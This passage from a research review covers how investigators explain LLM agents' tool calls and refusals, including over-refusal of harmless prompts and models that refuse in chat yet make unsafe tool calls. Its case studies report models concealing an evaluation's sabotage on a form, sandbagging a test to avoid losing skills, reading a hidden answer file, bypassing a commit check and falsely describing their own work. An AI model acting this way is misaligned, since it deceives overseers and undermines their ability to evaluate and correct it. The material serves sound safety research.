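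That benchmark uses a normalized logit difference. Scores far above 1 for some sets of components can hide failures for others, so Arora and colleagues also measured how often the original answer still outranks the alternative, which is a discrete test. The benchmark covers short tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on an agent's tool calls.

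### One verb and one vector

Gong and colleagues tested tool calls more directly, looking for the layers and positions that determine whether Qwen3-8B opens a call. They used their pairs of coding requests, which differ only in a verb such as *write* or *discuss*, and copied activations from the *write* run into the *discuss* run, one layer and position at a time. In the early layers, patching worked at the position of the verb. In later layers, it worked at the final position of the prompt, where the model predicts its first token. At layer 24 of 36, patching that final position restored the call in all held-out pairs.

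This locates the decision in the model but doesn't show that the decision takes a simple form. By layer 24, the activation at the final position reflects everything the earlier layers have computed about the next token, and the patch copies all of it. At the last layer, such a patch would succeed trivially, because the model predicts the next token from that activation alone.

The stronger evidence comes from adding and subtracting a single vector. Gong and colleagues computed it by subtracting the *discuss* activation from the *write* activation at layer 24 in each of 300 training pairs and averaging the differences. Adding the vector in held-out *discuss* runs raised the marker's average logit by 7.39, slightly more than the original gap, and produced a call every time. Subtracting it in *write* runs lowered the logit by 7.48 and prevented every call.

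They then applied the vector to requests unlike the ones it came from. In the hardest test, they applied it to the long customer-service conversations from the τ²-Bench benchmark, at 200 points where the model had called a tool and 200 where it had replied in text.

| Setting | Calls stopped by subtracting the vector | Calls produced by adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding requests | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database and email requests | 100% | 100% |
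| Requests without an action verb | 93.1% | – |
| τ²-Bench conversations | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| τ²-Bench, random vector of equal length | 1.5% | 0% |

The random vector shows that not just any push of this size would have done the same. But the drop from 100 to 36.7 percent suggests that, in a long run, much of what keeps a call in place lies outside this vector. Adding the vector raised the marker's logit by 19.42 on average, more than twice the rise that had been enough for every coding request, yet 30 percent of the text replies didn't change to calls. In those cases, the text reply's logit must have started far above the marker's or risen too.

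The vector's length may partly explain its weak effect in τ²-Bench. Gong and colleagues adjusted the length to fit each type of request for web search, databases and email, but used the vector unchanged in τ²-Bench. A longer vector would probably stop more calls, but that would be weaker evidence that the vector's direction was responsible. When they lengthened the vector by half for the requests without an action verb, it stopped every call, but a random vector of the same length also stopped 16.2 percent.

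The results also vary between models. Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven models and estimated a separate vector for each. The success rate on τ²-Bench, averaged over both directions, ranged from 48 to 85 percent and was 53 percent for Qwen3-8B. In Granite-3.3-8B, subtracting the vector stopped only 35.5 percent of calls when the request contained no action verb.

An investigator could apply this test to a recorded refund call. If subtracting the vector stops the call, the model's general readiness to use a tool was probably necessary for it. If the model still makes the call, which would be the more common result in conversations like those in τ²-Bench, the test doesn't explain why.

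### A default to call

Gong and colleagues found that the model mostly calls the tool by default and that verbs such as *discuss* make a call less likely, rather than *write* triggering it. They removed parts of the standing instructions and measured the average probability of a call for *discuss*-type and neutral requests.

| Instructions included | Neutral request | *Discuss*-type request |
|---|---|---|
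| Role, tool descriptions and format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role and tool descriptions | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |
| Role and format template | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The format template, which tells the model how to write a tool call, makes calling a tool the default. The tool descriptions make the model more selective, apparently because they let it judge whether the tool suits the request. The default applies only when there is a task to do, since the model made no calls in response to empty messages or unrelated questions. The near-zero row may be too low, because the measure counts only the standard opening marker and would miss calls that the model wrote in another format for lack of a template.

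Most of the difference between the two kinds of request arises in layers 20 to 23. Gong and colleagues split the MLP output of these layers into 655,360 features, each of which responds to particular kinds of text. Features that were more active for *discuss* contributed about twice as much to the difference as features that were more active for *write*. Switching off the five features that most strongly suppressed the tool call raised the call rate for *discuss* requests from 0 to 25.5 percent. That is a large effect for five features, but the remaining requests still got a text reply, so the suppression must be spread more widely.

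As with the late parcel, the result depends on the baseline. The word *write* seems to cause the tool call when compared with *discuss*, but it makes little difference when compared with a neutral request, because the model would probably have called the tool anyway. A developer whose agent calls tools too readily may therefore learn more by testing the format template than by looking for a trigger in the customer's message.

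### Attention to a tool and the choice of it

Attention seems to offer a more direct explanation. Each attention head spreads its weight over the earlier tokens, and anyone with an open-weight model can add up the weight on each tool's description. If an agent calls the wrong tool from a long list, the right tool's description may have received too little weight.

*Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) tested three small open-weight models on 300 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. The models chose the wrong tool in 198 of 900 cases. In 80 percent of those failures, the correct tool had received more attention than any other, compared with 21 percent expected by chance. The correct tool had received less attention than the chosen one in only about 10 percent of failures. High attention to a tool therefore doesn't explain why a model chose it, and an attention heat map would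 have suggested the wrong explanation for most of these failures.

Chen argues that the mistake happens later, when the model turns what it has read into a choice. Moving the correct tool to the top of the list fixed 18 percent of the failures, and repeating its description fixed 17 percent. Artificially increasing the attention to the correct tool fixed 91 percent, as did pushing the residual stream toward it. Chen's explanation is that the correct tool already gets the most attention, but only by a small margin, and the last layers don't give that margin enough weight unless something enlarges it.

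This part of the argument is less convincing because both successful interventions used knowledge of the right answer and could push toward it as hard as necessary. They might have worked whatever had caused the mistake. The attention boost also covered the tool's name, which makes copying the name easier. When Chen boosted only the rest of the description, the change fixed 44 percent of the failures but made 39 percent of the previously correct choices wrong.

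Many of the failures also came from the test procedure. Chen had the models score each tool's name instead of letting them write a call freely. When they wrote freely, they named the right tool 93 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent when they scored names. So at least two-thirds of the 198 failures would probably not have occurred in normal use.

Attention is still a useful clue. When a model was unsure, choosing whichever of its top three candidates received the most attention raised accuracy from 78 to 90 percent, without using the right answer. But the same rule lowered accuracy by 27 points in multi-step airline conversations, so it doesn't yet carry over to agents.

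### How to measure a refusal

A model may also refuse to act, which is harder to detect than a tool call because a refusal has no fixed opening marker. Researchers either have a judge label the complete reply or look at the scores the model assigns to possible opening words.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, use the second approach. They list tokens that typically open a refusal, R, and tokens that typically open a helpful answer, C, and compute

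refusal score = log Σ exp z(r) − log Σ exp z(c),

where the first sum runs over the tokens in R and the second over those in C. This is a margin between two groups of tokens, and it equals the logarithm of the odds of a refusal opening against a helpful one. The same calculation also works on the residual stream before and after each component, which shows how much that component added to the score.

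The drawback is that the opening may not match the rest of the reply, as when a disclaimer precedes harmful content. In six models that reason before they answer, Weng and colleagues found little push toward refusal during the reasoning, then a sharp rise just before the first word of the visible answer, so measuring at the first token of the reasoning would miss the rise.

A judge model reads the whole reply but returns only a label. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5 as the judge and compared 538 of its labels with those of Claude Fable 5, which matched 97.4 percent of the time. This agreement is reassuring, although two models from the same company may make some of the same mistakes.

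Weng and colleagues used their score to separate recognizing harm from refusing. They compared 18 models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, a simple classifier could already distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones by the models' internal activity, most easily from the output of attention heads in early layers. The training did not systematically make the prompts easier to distinguish, but in all 18 models it increased how much MLP blocks raised the refusal score for harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23 percent of this effect before the training and 64 percent after it.

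A classifier's success shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Weng and colleagues therefore patched the attention output in earlier layers, which changed the refusal score. When they then restored the later MLP blocks to their original outputs, much of the change disappeared. The information that leads to a refusal thus seems to pass from attention to the later MLP blocks.

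### Harmless requests that models refuse

Models also refuse harmless requests, often because of a word that sounds dangerous. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 340 safe prompts of this kind, such as a question about how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights. In 25 of the prompts, the request contained a violent verb and was safe only because of the verb's object. Qwen2-VL, a model for text and images, refused 40 percent of these 25 prompts, while Llama 3.3 fully refused none of them.

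Each prompt came with a note of the words likely to cause a refusal, so Yuan and colleagues could test whether attribution methods pick out the same words. With Llama 3.1 8B, SHAP matched the notes with an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients with 0.76 and leave-one-out with 0.71, so all three are useful for finding suspicious words. But the notes list the words people expected to cause a refusal, so a method that correctly identified a less obvious reason would score lower.

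Weng and colleagues' measurements fit the idea that such words set off the usual response to harm. Harmless prompts that models wrongly refused had higher harm-recognition scores than harmless prompts that they answered, and usually a stronger push toward refusal. These wrong refusals seem to come mainly from errors in recognizing harm. Harmful requests that get past safeguards are more varied. Some produce weak signals at both stages, while others still produce a harm-recognition signal but a weaker push toward refusal than usual.

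### Not knowing and not being willing

Yuan and colleagues had people grade the replies. Under one of their rules, graders counted it as a partial refusal when a model was asked for a fictional character's passport number and replied that it didn't know. The category of refusals therefore mixes replies from models that lack information with replies from models that withhold it, and both may write "I can't help with that" for different reasons.

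*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examines whether the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism. Son, Kim and colleagues built 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something that doesn't exist, another asks for something sensitive, such as a private person's phone number, and the other two are close variants that a model can answer. They subtracted the activations for each answerable variant from those for its counterpart, then averaged the differences separately for each kind of refusal. This gave one direction for knowledge-based refusals and another for safety-based ones.

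In six models, the cosine similarity of the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, so they overlap substantially but not completely. A classifier trained on safety-based refusals identified knowledge-based ones with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but one trained on knowledge-based refusals identified safety-based ones with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, not much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

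The differences between the two kinds of refusal become prominent only in the last layers, where the knowledge-based direction promotes words about what is currently available and the safety-based direction promotes words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. If that is right, the model may select its stated reason after it has committed to refusing, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the reason produced the decision.

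The order of the layers is only indirect evidence for this, since the classifiers could already partly distinguish the two kinds in early layers. Son and colleagues also kept only the clearest cases, the sets in which all six models refused both problematic prompts and answered both variants. A support agent that declines a refund because it can't find the order and also suspects fraud might not fit the pattern as well.

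### How far one direction goes

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal in chat models. Removing it suppressed refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gupta and colleagues repeated both tests on five models and only partly reproduced the result.

Removing the direction lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests in three models, by between 12 points (Llama 3.1 70B) and 35 points (Command R 7B). It raised the rate in Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 27B. Adding the direction made Qwen refuse 33 percent of harmless requests and Llama 24 percent, but had almost no effect on Mistral 7B or Gemma. In Command R, half of the resulting text was too garbled to interpret.

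This doesn't refute the earlier finding. Gupta and colleagues chose each model's layer by a different rule from Arditi and colleagues, and only Command R's direction passed the latter's check for side effects on ordinary text. Removing the direction also lowered refusals most in Command R. A better choice of direction might have worked in the other models, although no candidate layer in Mistral or Gemma passed the check. A single direction clearly matters in some models, but an investigator can't assume that one accounts for refusals in a new model.

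### Refusing in text and acting through a tool

For an agent, it matters more whether a model that refuses a request in conversation also refuses to carry it out. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six leading models in six regulated fields and found that they sometimes refused in text but still attempted the forbidden tool call. This happened in 219 cases even when the standing instructions stressed safety. The wording of those instructions changed the rate of safe tool use by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

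Gupta and colleagues gave models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each once as ordinary chat and once with tools available. They counted a call as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by leaving out a required authorization. Such rules avoid the uncertainty of a judge and gave false alarms in only 1.4 to 3.4 percent of harmless runs. The first two columns of the table show how often each model refused in chat, and how often it then made an unsafe call for a request it had refused in chat.

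| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to an unsafe call | Unsafe calls stopped by restoring the refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 90% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 34% |

Refusal in chat is a poor guide to these results. Qwen and Llama refused equally often, but Qwen made unsafe calls more than twice as often afterwards. Command R seems the safest mainly because it rarely used tools. It made a call for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

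The last column comes from a patching experiment. In four of the five models, activity along the refusal direction was weaker when tools were available than in chat. Weaker activity also predicted unsafe calls in all five. If we pick one case with an unsafe call and one without, the unsafe one had the weaker signal 76 to 86 percent of the time. Gupta and colleagues then reset the signal in the tool run to its value in the matching chat run. Except in Gemma, this stopped only a minority of the unsafe calls. (Gemma and Command R made few unsafe calls to begin with, so their percentages are less certain.)

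The signal predicts unsafe calls much better than it controls them. Where restoring it helped, the model usually made no call instead of a safer one, and 80 to 96 percent of the calls it still made were unsafe. The refusal direction seems to affect whether the model acts more than how it acts. It resembles the suppression that Gong and colleagues found for *discuss* in this way, although neither group tested whether the two share features.

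Part of the gap may come from how the requests were worded. The requests in the tool runs explicitly named the tools, while the chat requests didn't mention them, so Gupta and colleagues can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of having tools. Running the chat wording with tools available, and the tool wording without them, would show how much each contributes.

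## How do investigators find out why an agent did something unexpected?

When an agent does something nobody wanted, investigators change the wording of the request and compare how often the agent does the same thing. This requires no access to the model's internals. Suppose a company's coding agent puts a bug into the program that monitors it. The agent may have been trying to disable the monitor, or it may have misread its task. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026), a filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough for a confused agent, but an agent that meant to escape oversight would work around it.

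That post calls such investigations model forensics. It counts a harmful action as misalignment if the model knew that the action went against the user's wishes, and as a mistake if the model didn't realize it was causing harm. It also lists ten alarming behaviors for which researchers found harmless explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after researchers planted false, damaging claims about Anthropic in the results it received. The model took the claims for a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore. Ten selected cases don't show how often alarming behavior is harmless, but they do show that investigators can't tell misalignment from a mistake by looking at the action alone.

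A "motive" here means a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations. Investigators can look for these factors without assuming the model has intentions like a person's.

### From a transcript to an experiment

In a post written during the MATS research program, Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues (2026) start by reading many transcripts of the agent's runs, including the reasoning the model writes before it acts. This reasoning may not reflect what drove the choice, so they use it mainly as a source of hypotheses. They then edit one feature of the prompt or environment, run the agent many times with and without the edit, and compare how often the behavior occurs. They test edits one at a time before combining them.

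An edit is most useful when competing hypotheses predict different results. In one environment from Singh and colleagues, the model DeepSeek R1 takes a simple math test and finds a note from an earlier copy of itself, which had replaced the questions with easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 is then asked on a form whether it noticed anything suspicious, and in 46.9 percent of runs it answered no. R1 might have been trying to prevent its use in weapons, or to stay consistent with its earlier self. If only the weapons mattered, it should make little difference who changed the questions. When Singh and colleagues attributed the change to a whistleblowing employee instead, the share of false answers fell to 7.4 percent. In other models, the share fell by at most half.

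They also checked two other explanations. One was that R1 didn't consider the note relevant to the form, but when the earlier copy had changed the questions for fun, R1 concealed this in only 1 of 86 runs. The other was that R1 trusted a note from itself more, but its reasoning expressed doubt about the note almost as often in the original version (12.2 percent of runs) as in the employee version (16.6 percent).

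Finally, they intervened in R1's reasoning. Whenever R1 wrote a sentence that relied on who had written the note, the software rejected it and had R1 write another. This lowered the share of false answers from 46.9 to 33.0 percent, about a third of the drop produced by changing the note's author. The sentences therefore affected R1's answers, but the author's identity seems to have influenced R1 in other ways too.

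Nobody knows the true cause in such cases, so *Model Incrimination*, a paper presented at ICML 2026, relies on agreement between independent experiments. It applies this approach to six simulated environments and concludes that simple methods, such as reading the agent's reasoning and editing the environment, are highly effective.

### An email to investors

In a more complicated case, most of the causes turned out to be partial. Singh and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. The agent found an internal legal review among the company's documents. The review showed that the main client, a government security agency that provided 73 percent of revenue, used the product to monitor an ethnic minority. The email would go out whether or not the agent edited it.

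In 65 percent of runs, the agent disclosed the problem in the email. In most of the others, it improved the pitch and left the problem out. Another model, DeepSeek V3.2, never disclosed it, so the situation doesn't produce the behavior in every model.

The transcripts suggested several reasons for disclosure, including ethical objections, legal duties and a wish to protect the investors or the company. The agent also often mentioned that it was working without supervision. Singh and colleagues tested each of these with at least one edit.

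| Edit | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The legal review raises no concerns | 0% |
| The product monitors vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| No mention that people rarely check the logs | 51% |
| The review says that investors face no risk | 54% |
| The review says that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| The prompt says that disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
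| The company is in Sweden | 59% |
| Several edits combined, including the move to Sweden | 3% |

Removing the ethical problem had about twice the effect of the next largest single edit in the table, apart from the control that removed every concern. The agent still disclosed in 35 percent of runs because other reasons remained, so the disclosure, like the refund, was partly overdetermined.

The country shows how strong causes can hide a weaker one.

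| Reasons removed beforehand | Myanmar | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 59% |
| Several, including the ethical and legal ones | 18% | 13% |
| The same, plus a sentence about misleading investors | 19% | 3% |

The sentence in the last row says that the company's materials for investors describe the client's business only as "regional security services". Removing it made almost no difference while the company was in Myanmar, and moving the company to Sweden made little difference while the sentence was there. Doing both nearly ended the disclosures. The interaction between the two, calculated as for pairs of facts in the refund case, is 18 − 19 − 13 + 3 = −11 percentage points, so each can partly replace the other. (The 6-point drop in the first row doesn't show that the country had no effect there either, since an investigator would need about a thousand runs of each version to detect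 a shift that small reliably.)

Changing the email's recipient made the largest difference. The agent disclosed in 88 percent of runs when it wrote to the board, 65 percent for new investors and 56 percent for a company considering an acquisition. The rate was 29 percent for a reporter, 23 percent for a regulator, 16 percent for an internal newsletter and 11 percent for landlords. Singh and colleagues conclude that the agent mainly warns people who could lose money by acting on incomplete information, since a purely ethical objection should have led to more uniform rates.

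That explanation fits, but these recipients also differ in other ways. A board, unlike a reporter, is entitled to read an internal legal review, so the agent may have been respecting confidentiality. An investigator could test this by asking the agent to write to a reporter about a review the company had already published.

An edit's effect may also not carry over to a similar case. In a version where the surveillance was used to relocate people for construction projects, a general statement that everything was lawful lowered the disclosure rate from 62 to 33 percent. A statement citing particular laws lowered it only to 46 percent, and Singh and colleagues are unsure why the vaguer statement had the larger effect. In another version, where the company helped find new nicotine users among young adults, neither statement lowered the rate by more than 9 percentage points.

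### The reasons the agent gave

Singh and colleagues also required the agent to write a short justification whenever it changed the email, and had a language model sort the reasons. In runs with disclosure, protecting investors and legal compliance were each mentioned in at least 96 percent of the justifications, and ethical concerns in 84 percent. Yet removing the ethical problem lowered disclosure by 30 points, while telling the agent that investors faced no risk lowered it by only 11, and telling it that the operations were lawful lowered it by 9.

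When the agent had to rank five motives after a run, it most often put human rights first, legal compliance second and investor protection only fourth. The ranking matches the edits better, but an auditor who had only the agent's statements wouldn't know which version to believe.

The mismatch between the agent's stated reasons and the measured effects also depends on which edit is used to represent each reason. Replacing the investors with landlords lowered disclosure by 54 points, more than removing the ethical problem did. If that edit is the better test of whether the agent wanted to protect investors, the frequent mentions of investors in its justifications were warranted. Removing the ethical problem doesn't test only ethical motives either, because investors have financial reasons to care whether a company is involved in human rights abuses. The experiments show fairly clearly that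 both the surveillance and the recipient mattered, but they don't show that one motive was the main one.

### When an edit changes the wrong thing

Singh and colleagues consider this the main difficulty of the method. An investigator knows which words they changed, but not how the model interpreted the change.

An edit can change too little, leaving some of the confusion it was meant to remove. In a different math test, DeepSeek R1 read that a score above 50 percent would lead developers to remove its skills instead of deploying it. It deliberately gave wrong answers in 60.5 percent of runs, which looks like self-preservation, but its reasoning often showed confusion about whether the user wanted a low score. Singh and colleagues therefore added a sentence saying that they wanted to measure its maximum ability, and the rate fell to 34.9 percent. In many of the runs where R1 still gave wrong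 answers, it had read the new sentence and still concluded that it was supposed to score low, so self-preservation may not explain the remaining rate.

More thorough edits clarified that the threat still applied but the user hadn't meant the model to see it. Together, these edits lowered the rate to 4.2 percent, and the same approach lowered it from 31.6 percent to zero in OpenAI's o3. Singh and colleagues conclude that the confusion explains nearly all of the behavior. The edits also made the threat less prominent, which could itself reduce self-preservation, so the signs of confusion in R1's reasoning are important evidence.

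An edit can also introduce a new cause. Kimi K2 Thinking had 15 guesses to find a secret number, and the program that answered "higher" or "lower" was wrong 30 percent of the time. The program's code revealed which file contained the number, and the model read that file in 76.8 percent of runs. When Singh and colleagues presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious test, the rate fell to 56.5 percent. But the model also treated the task more often as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which encouraged it to look for the file. The 20-point drop therefore probably understates how much presenting the task as a serious test had contributed.

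Reading the reasoning before and after an edit can reveal both problems. The justifications helped in the same way with the investor email. After an edit made the product monitor only vehicles, the stated reasons no longer included human rights and ethical concerns fell from 84 to 26 percent, so the edit had removed most of what it was meant to remove. Investigators can also make the same change in several ways. If every version shifts the behavior in the same direction, the shift is less likely to be a side effect of any one version.

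Sometimes the cause is how the model's reasoning happens to begin, rather than a separate feature of the prompt that an investigator could delete. In the secret-number task, the model usually cheated when it began by thinking about the rules and how someone would grade it, and usually didn't when it began with the search problem itself. Kimi K2.5 cheated in 6 of 99 runs when it started from the prompt alone. Singh and colleagues then had it continue from the first paragraph of one cheating run, and it cheated in 25 of 29 continuations. The prompt was the same throughout, so much of the difference between runs came from the opening of the reasoning.

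### When the agent suspects a test

An agent may behave differently when it recognizes that a situation is artificial. In some runs, Kimi K2.5 wrote that the investor email looked like a test of its ethics. Singh and colleagues distinguish between a model that merely notices that a situation is artificial and one that infers what the test measures and adjusts its behavior. Only a model that knows what is being measured has a clear way to influence the result.

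They looked for such remarks in every run and excluded the runs that contained one, fewer than 10 percent, from the analysis. Rates of disclosure, refusal and silence were nearly the same in runs with and without such remarks. Open suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic also chose the main case studies in one of its audits from runs in which the model didn't mention being evaluated, and acknowledges that this is far from enough.

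Models don't always behave better when they suspect they're being tested. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites a study of Gemini models that recognized a test for a particular harmful action and then took that action on purpose. An investigator therefore can't correct for suspicion by assuming that an agent would behave worse outside the test.

The problem is greatest when a test finds nothing. In one of the post's cases, Kimi K2 Thinking has to commit a small change to a code library, but a check blocks the commit because of many older errors. In 13 percent of runs, it disobeyed its instructions and got around the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as one would expect if it was avoiding work. To find out whether it knew that the developer would disapprove, the investigators let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would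 see. If it was hiding the shortcut, it should have chosen a narrow review more often when it got around the check than when it fixed all the errors, but the investigators never saw this difference.

This could mean that the model saw nothing wrong with the shortcut, suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of review, or was willing to take a shortcut but not to hide it. The post concludes that the laziness was real and that there is no substantial evidence of misalignment, but acknowledges that this could easily be wrong.

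### Automating the investigation

Investigations like these take a lot of work. *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026 by researchers in the Anthropic Fellows program, describes a system called CHIVE that automates them. It draws 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, and a language model reads them and flags unexpected behavior. The model also writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a response contains a certain error, and this question stays the same for the rest of the investigation. An AI investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, draws new responses and measures how often the answer is still yes. A separate judge then rates how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2.

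Most of the prompts come from ordinary chats, and about 9 percent involve tools or standing instructions. In one of the tool prompts, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform. Google's Gemma 3 27B called a tool to look up the goals of a channel named "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared only as a default value in the description of a different tool. When the investigator changed that default to an invented name, the model stopped looking up "xqc".

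Another investigation shows how several edits can narrow down a cause. A user asked Gemma to explain some code containing this function:

`randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min`

`randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number between 2 and 11, but Gemma wrote "between 2 and 9" or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. Gemma made errors in 57 percent of responses when the names were "upper" and "lower", and in 73 percent when they were "max" and "min" with a comment explaining what each parameter did. Removing the surrounding code made no real difference. These results support the explanation that the names led Gemma to expect a certain range, even though it had traced each step of the calculation correctly.

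### Do tools that read activations help?

The researchers also used the recorded experiments to test other methods of explanation. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. In some tests, Claude could also use one of three tools that read the activations of the model under study. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder splits them into labeled features. Investigators had used all three to uncover behaviors deliberately trained into models.

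None of the tools improved the predictions. The table gives the probability that Claude gave a higher rating to an edit that mattered than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The test covered 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma.

| Information available | Score |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
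| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

GPT-5.5 didn't benefit from the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. The result was the same for a second model under study.

The tools' output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly described the causal connection for only three of 479 edits that changed the behavior. In the Twitch case, it described famous streamers at the point where Gemma wrote "xqc", the name of a famous streamer. Claude inferred that Gemma had chosen the channel for its fame and wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Without the tool, Claude had leaned toward the right answer.

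In a summary of the work, the researchers give several reasons not to generalize too far. Anyone who can run the model can test the edit directly, but auditors most need these tools when they can't run such a test. Most of the behaviors were also simple, such as coding mistakes, and a model may represent more complex behavior, such as deceiving a grader, more distinctly. Auditors also often want to know what a model believed, such as whether it considered its actions legitimate, rather than what would have changed its behavior. But the researchers point out that such a belief is usually reassuring only because it implies the model would otherwise have acted differently. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

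The tools were also limited to reading activations. The researchers excluded activation patching because changing the model's internal state comes close to running the experiment that Claude was supposed to predict. The result is therefore not evidence against patching or steering.

The choice of cases also limits the result. The researchers counted an edit as mattering if it shifted the behavior by at least 50 points and as not mattering if it shifted it by 15 or less, and they left out everything in between. Replacing the investors with landlords would have counted as mattering, but none of the edits that targeted a single reason in the table for the investor email would have. The researchers would have left out the 30-point effect of removing the ethical problem and counted the smaller effects in that table as no effect. The test therefore favors behaviors with one decisive cause, which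 are also the easiest to explain from a transcript.

### Can the agent explain itself?

Asking the agent why it acted would be much quicker than running experiments. Investigators can make its answer testable by asking what change to the input would have led to a different choice. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, presented at EMNLP 2025, found that models usually suggested changes that did flip their answer but were far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually suggested one too small to flip the answer. In the refund example, the agent might suggest deleting all four facts when deleting two is enough. Asked for the smallest change, it might suggest deleting only the membership, after which it would still pay.

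A model's account of its conduct can also depend on whether it knows the conduct was its own. After Kimi K2 Thinking had read the file with the secret number, Singh and colleagues asked it whether its solution was legitimate, and it said yes in 16 of 20 runs. When they presented the same kind of run as someone else's work, it never said yes. In a separate test, they told it that an auditor without access to the logs wanted to know how it had found the number. In 4 of 20 runs, it falsely claimed to have searched for the number.

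The reasoning a model writes before choosing doesn't always mention what influenced the choice, either. In one investigation by CHIVE, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and in its reasoning it cited the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

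Training on measured results can improve a model's predictions about itself. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000 questions each about whether a particular edit would change their behavior. The correct answers came from CHIVE's experiments. Both models then did much better on new investigations, including ones based on a different source of conversations. On each set, they scored within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

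They also improved on a task that the training hadn't covered. The researchers added a hint to a question, such as the user's opinion, and asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time. After training, when the hint was the user's opinion about who was at fault in a dispute, it answered yes in 82 percent of cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 9 percent of cases where it hadn't. The larger model also improved, but it answered yes in only 11 percent of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its answer, up from none.

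These gains don't seem to come from introspection. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as that model predicted its own, so neither appeared to use information that an outside observer lacked. Earlier experiments with hints had given conflicting results, and the researchers suggest that an advantage for self-prediction might still appear with more training data. For now, a developer who wants such predictions could just as well train a separate model and leave the agent unchanged.

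A yes-or-no prediction also requires someone to have thought of the right edit, so the researchers trained the same two models to explain their behavior in their own words. The larger model became better at recognizing when a hint had influenced it, but the smaller one didn't. On new investigations, the explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but made the strongest models less accurate, because the explanations included confident claims about what specific edits would do, and these were often wrong.

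## How can an explanation be checked?

Researchers mostly check explanations in one of four ways. They plant a cause and see whether a method finds it, ask people to mark the responsible passage or step, delete the passages that the method credits most, or run the agent again with a different action. A method can do well on one test and badly on another because the tests measure different things.

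### Planted causes

A researcher who plants a cause knows the right answer in advance. Shah did this with small synthetic models, and *Who&When Pro* does it with real agents. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects an error, producing 12,326 failed runs with known causes. Each run had succeeded without the error, which is good reason to blame the error for the failure.

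But planted errors can differ from the ones agents make on their own. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines a benchmark that contains both. A simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but it did better on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones, so a different mix would have broken the tie. A method's success on planted errors is therefore little evidence that it can find natural ones.

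### Human labels

For natural failures, people can read the run and mark the step they hold responsible. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators experienced in debugging such systems first labeled failed runs independently. Their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats some of this disagreement as reasonable, because annotators can have different ideas of how the agent should have done the task. Its annotators judge every step separately, and the benchmark keeps their differing judgments.

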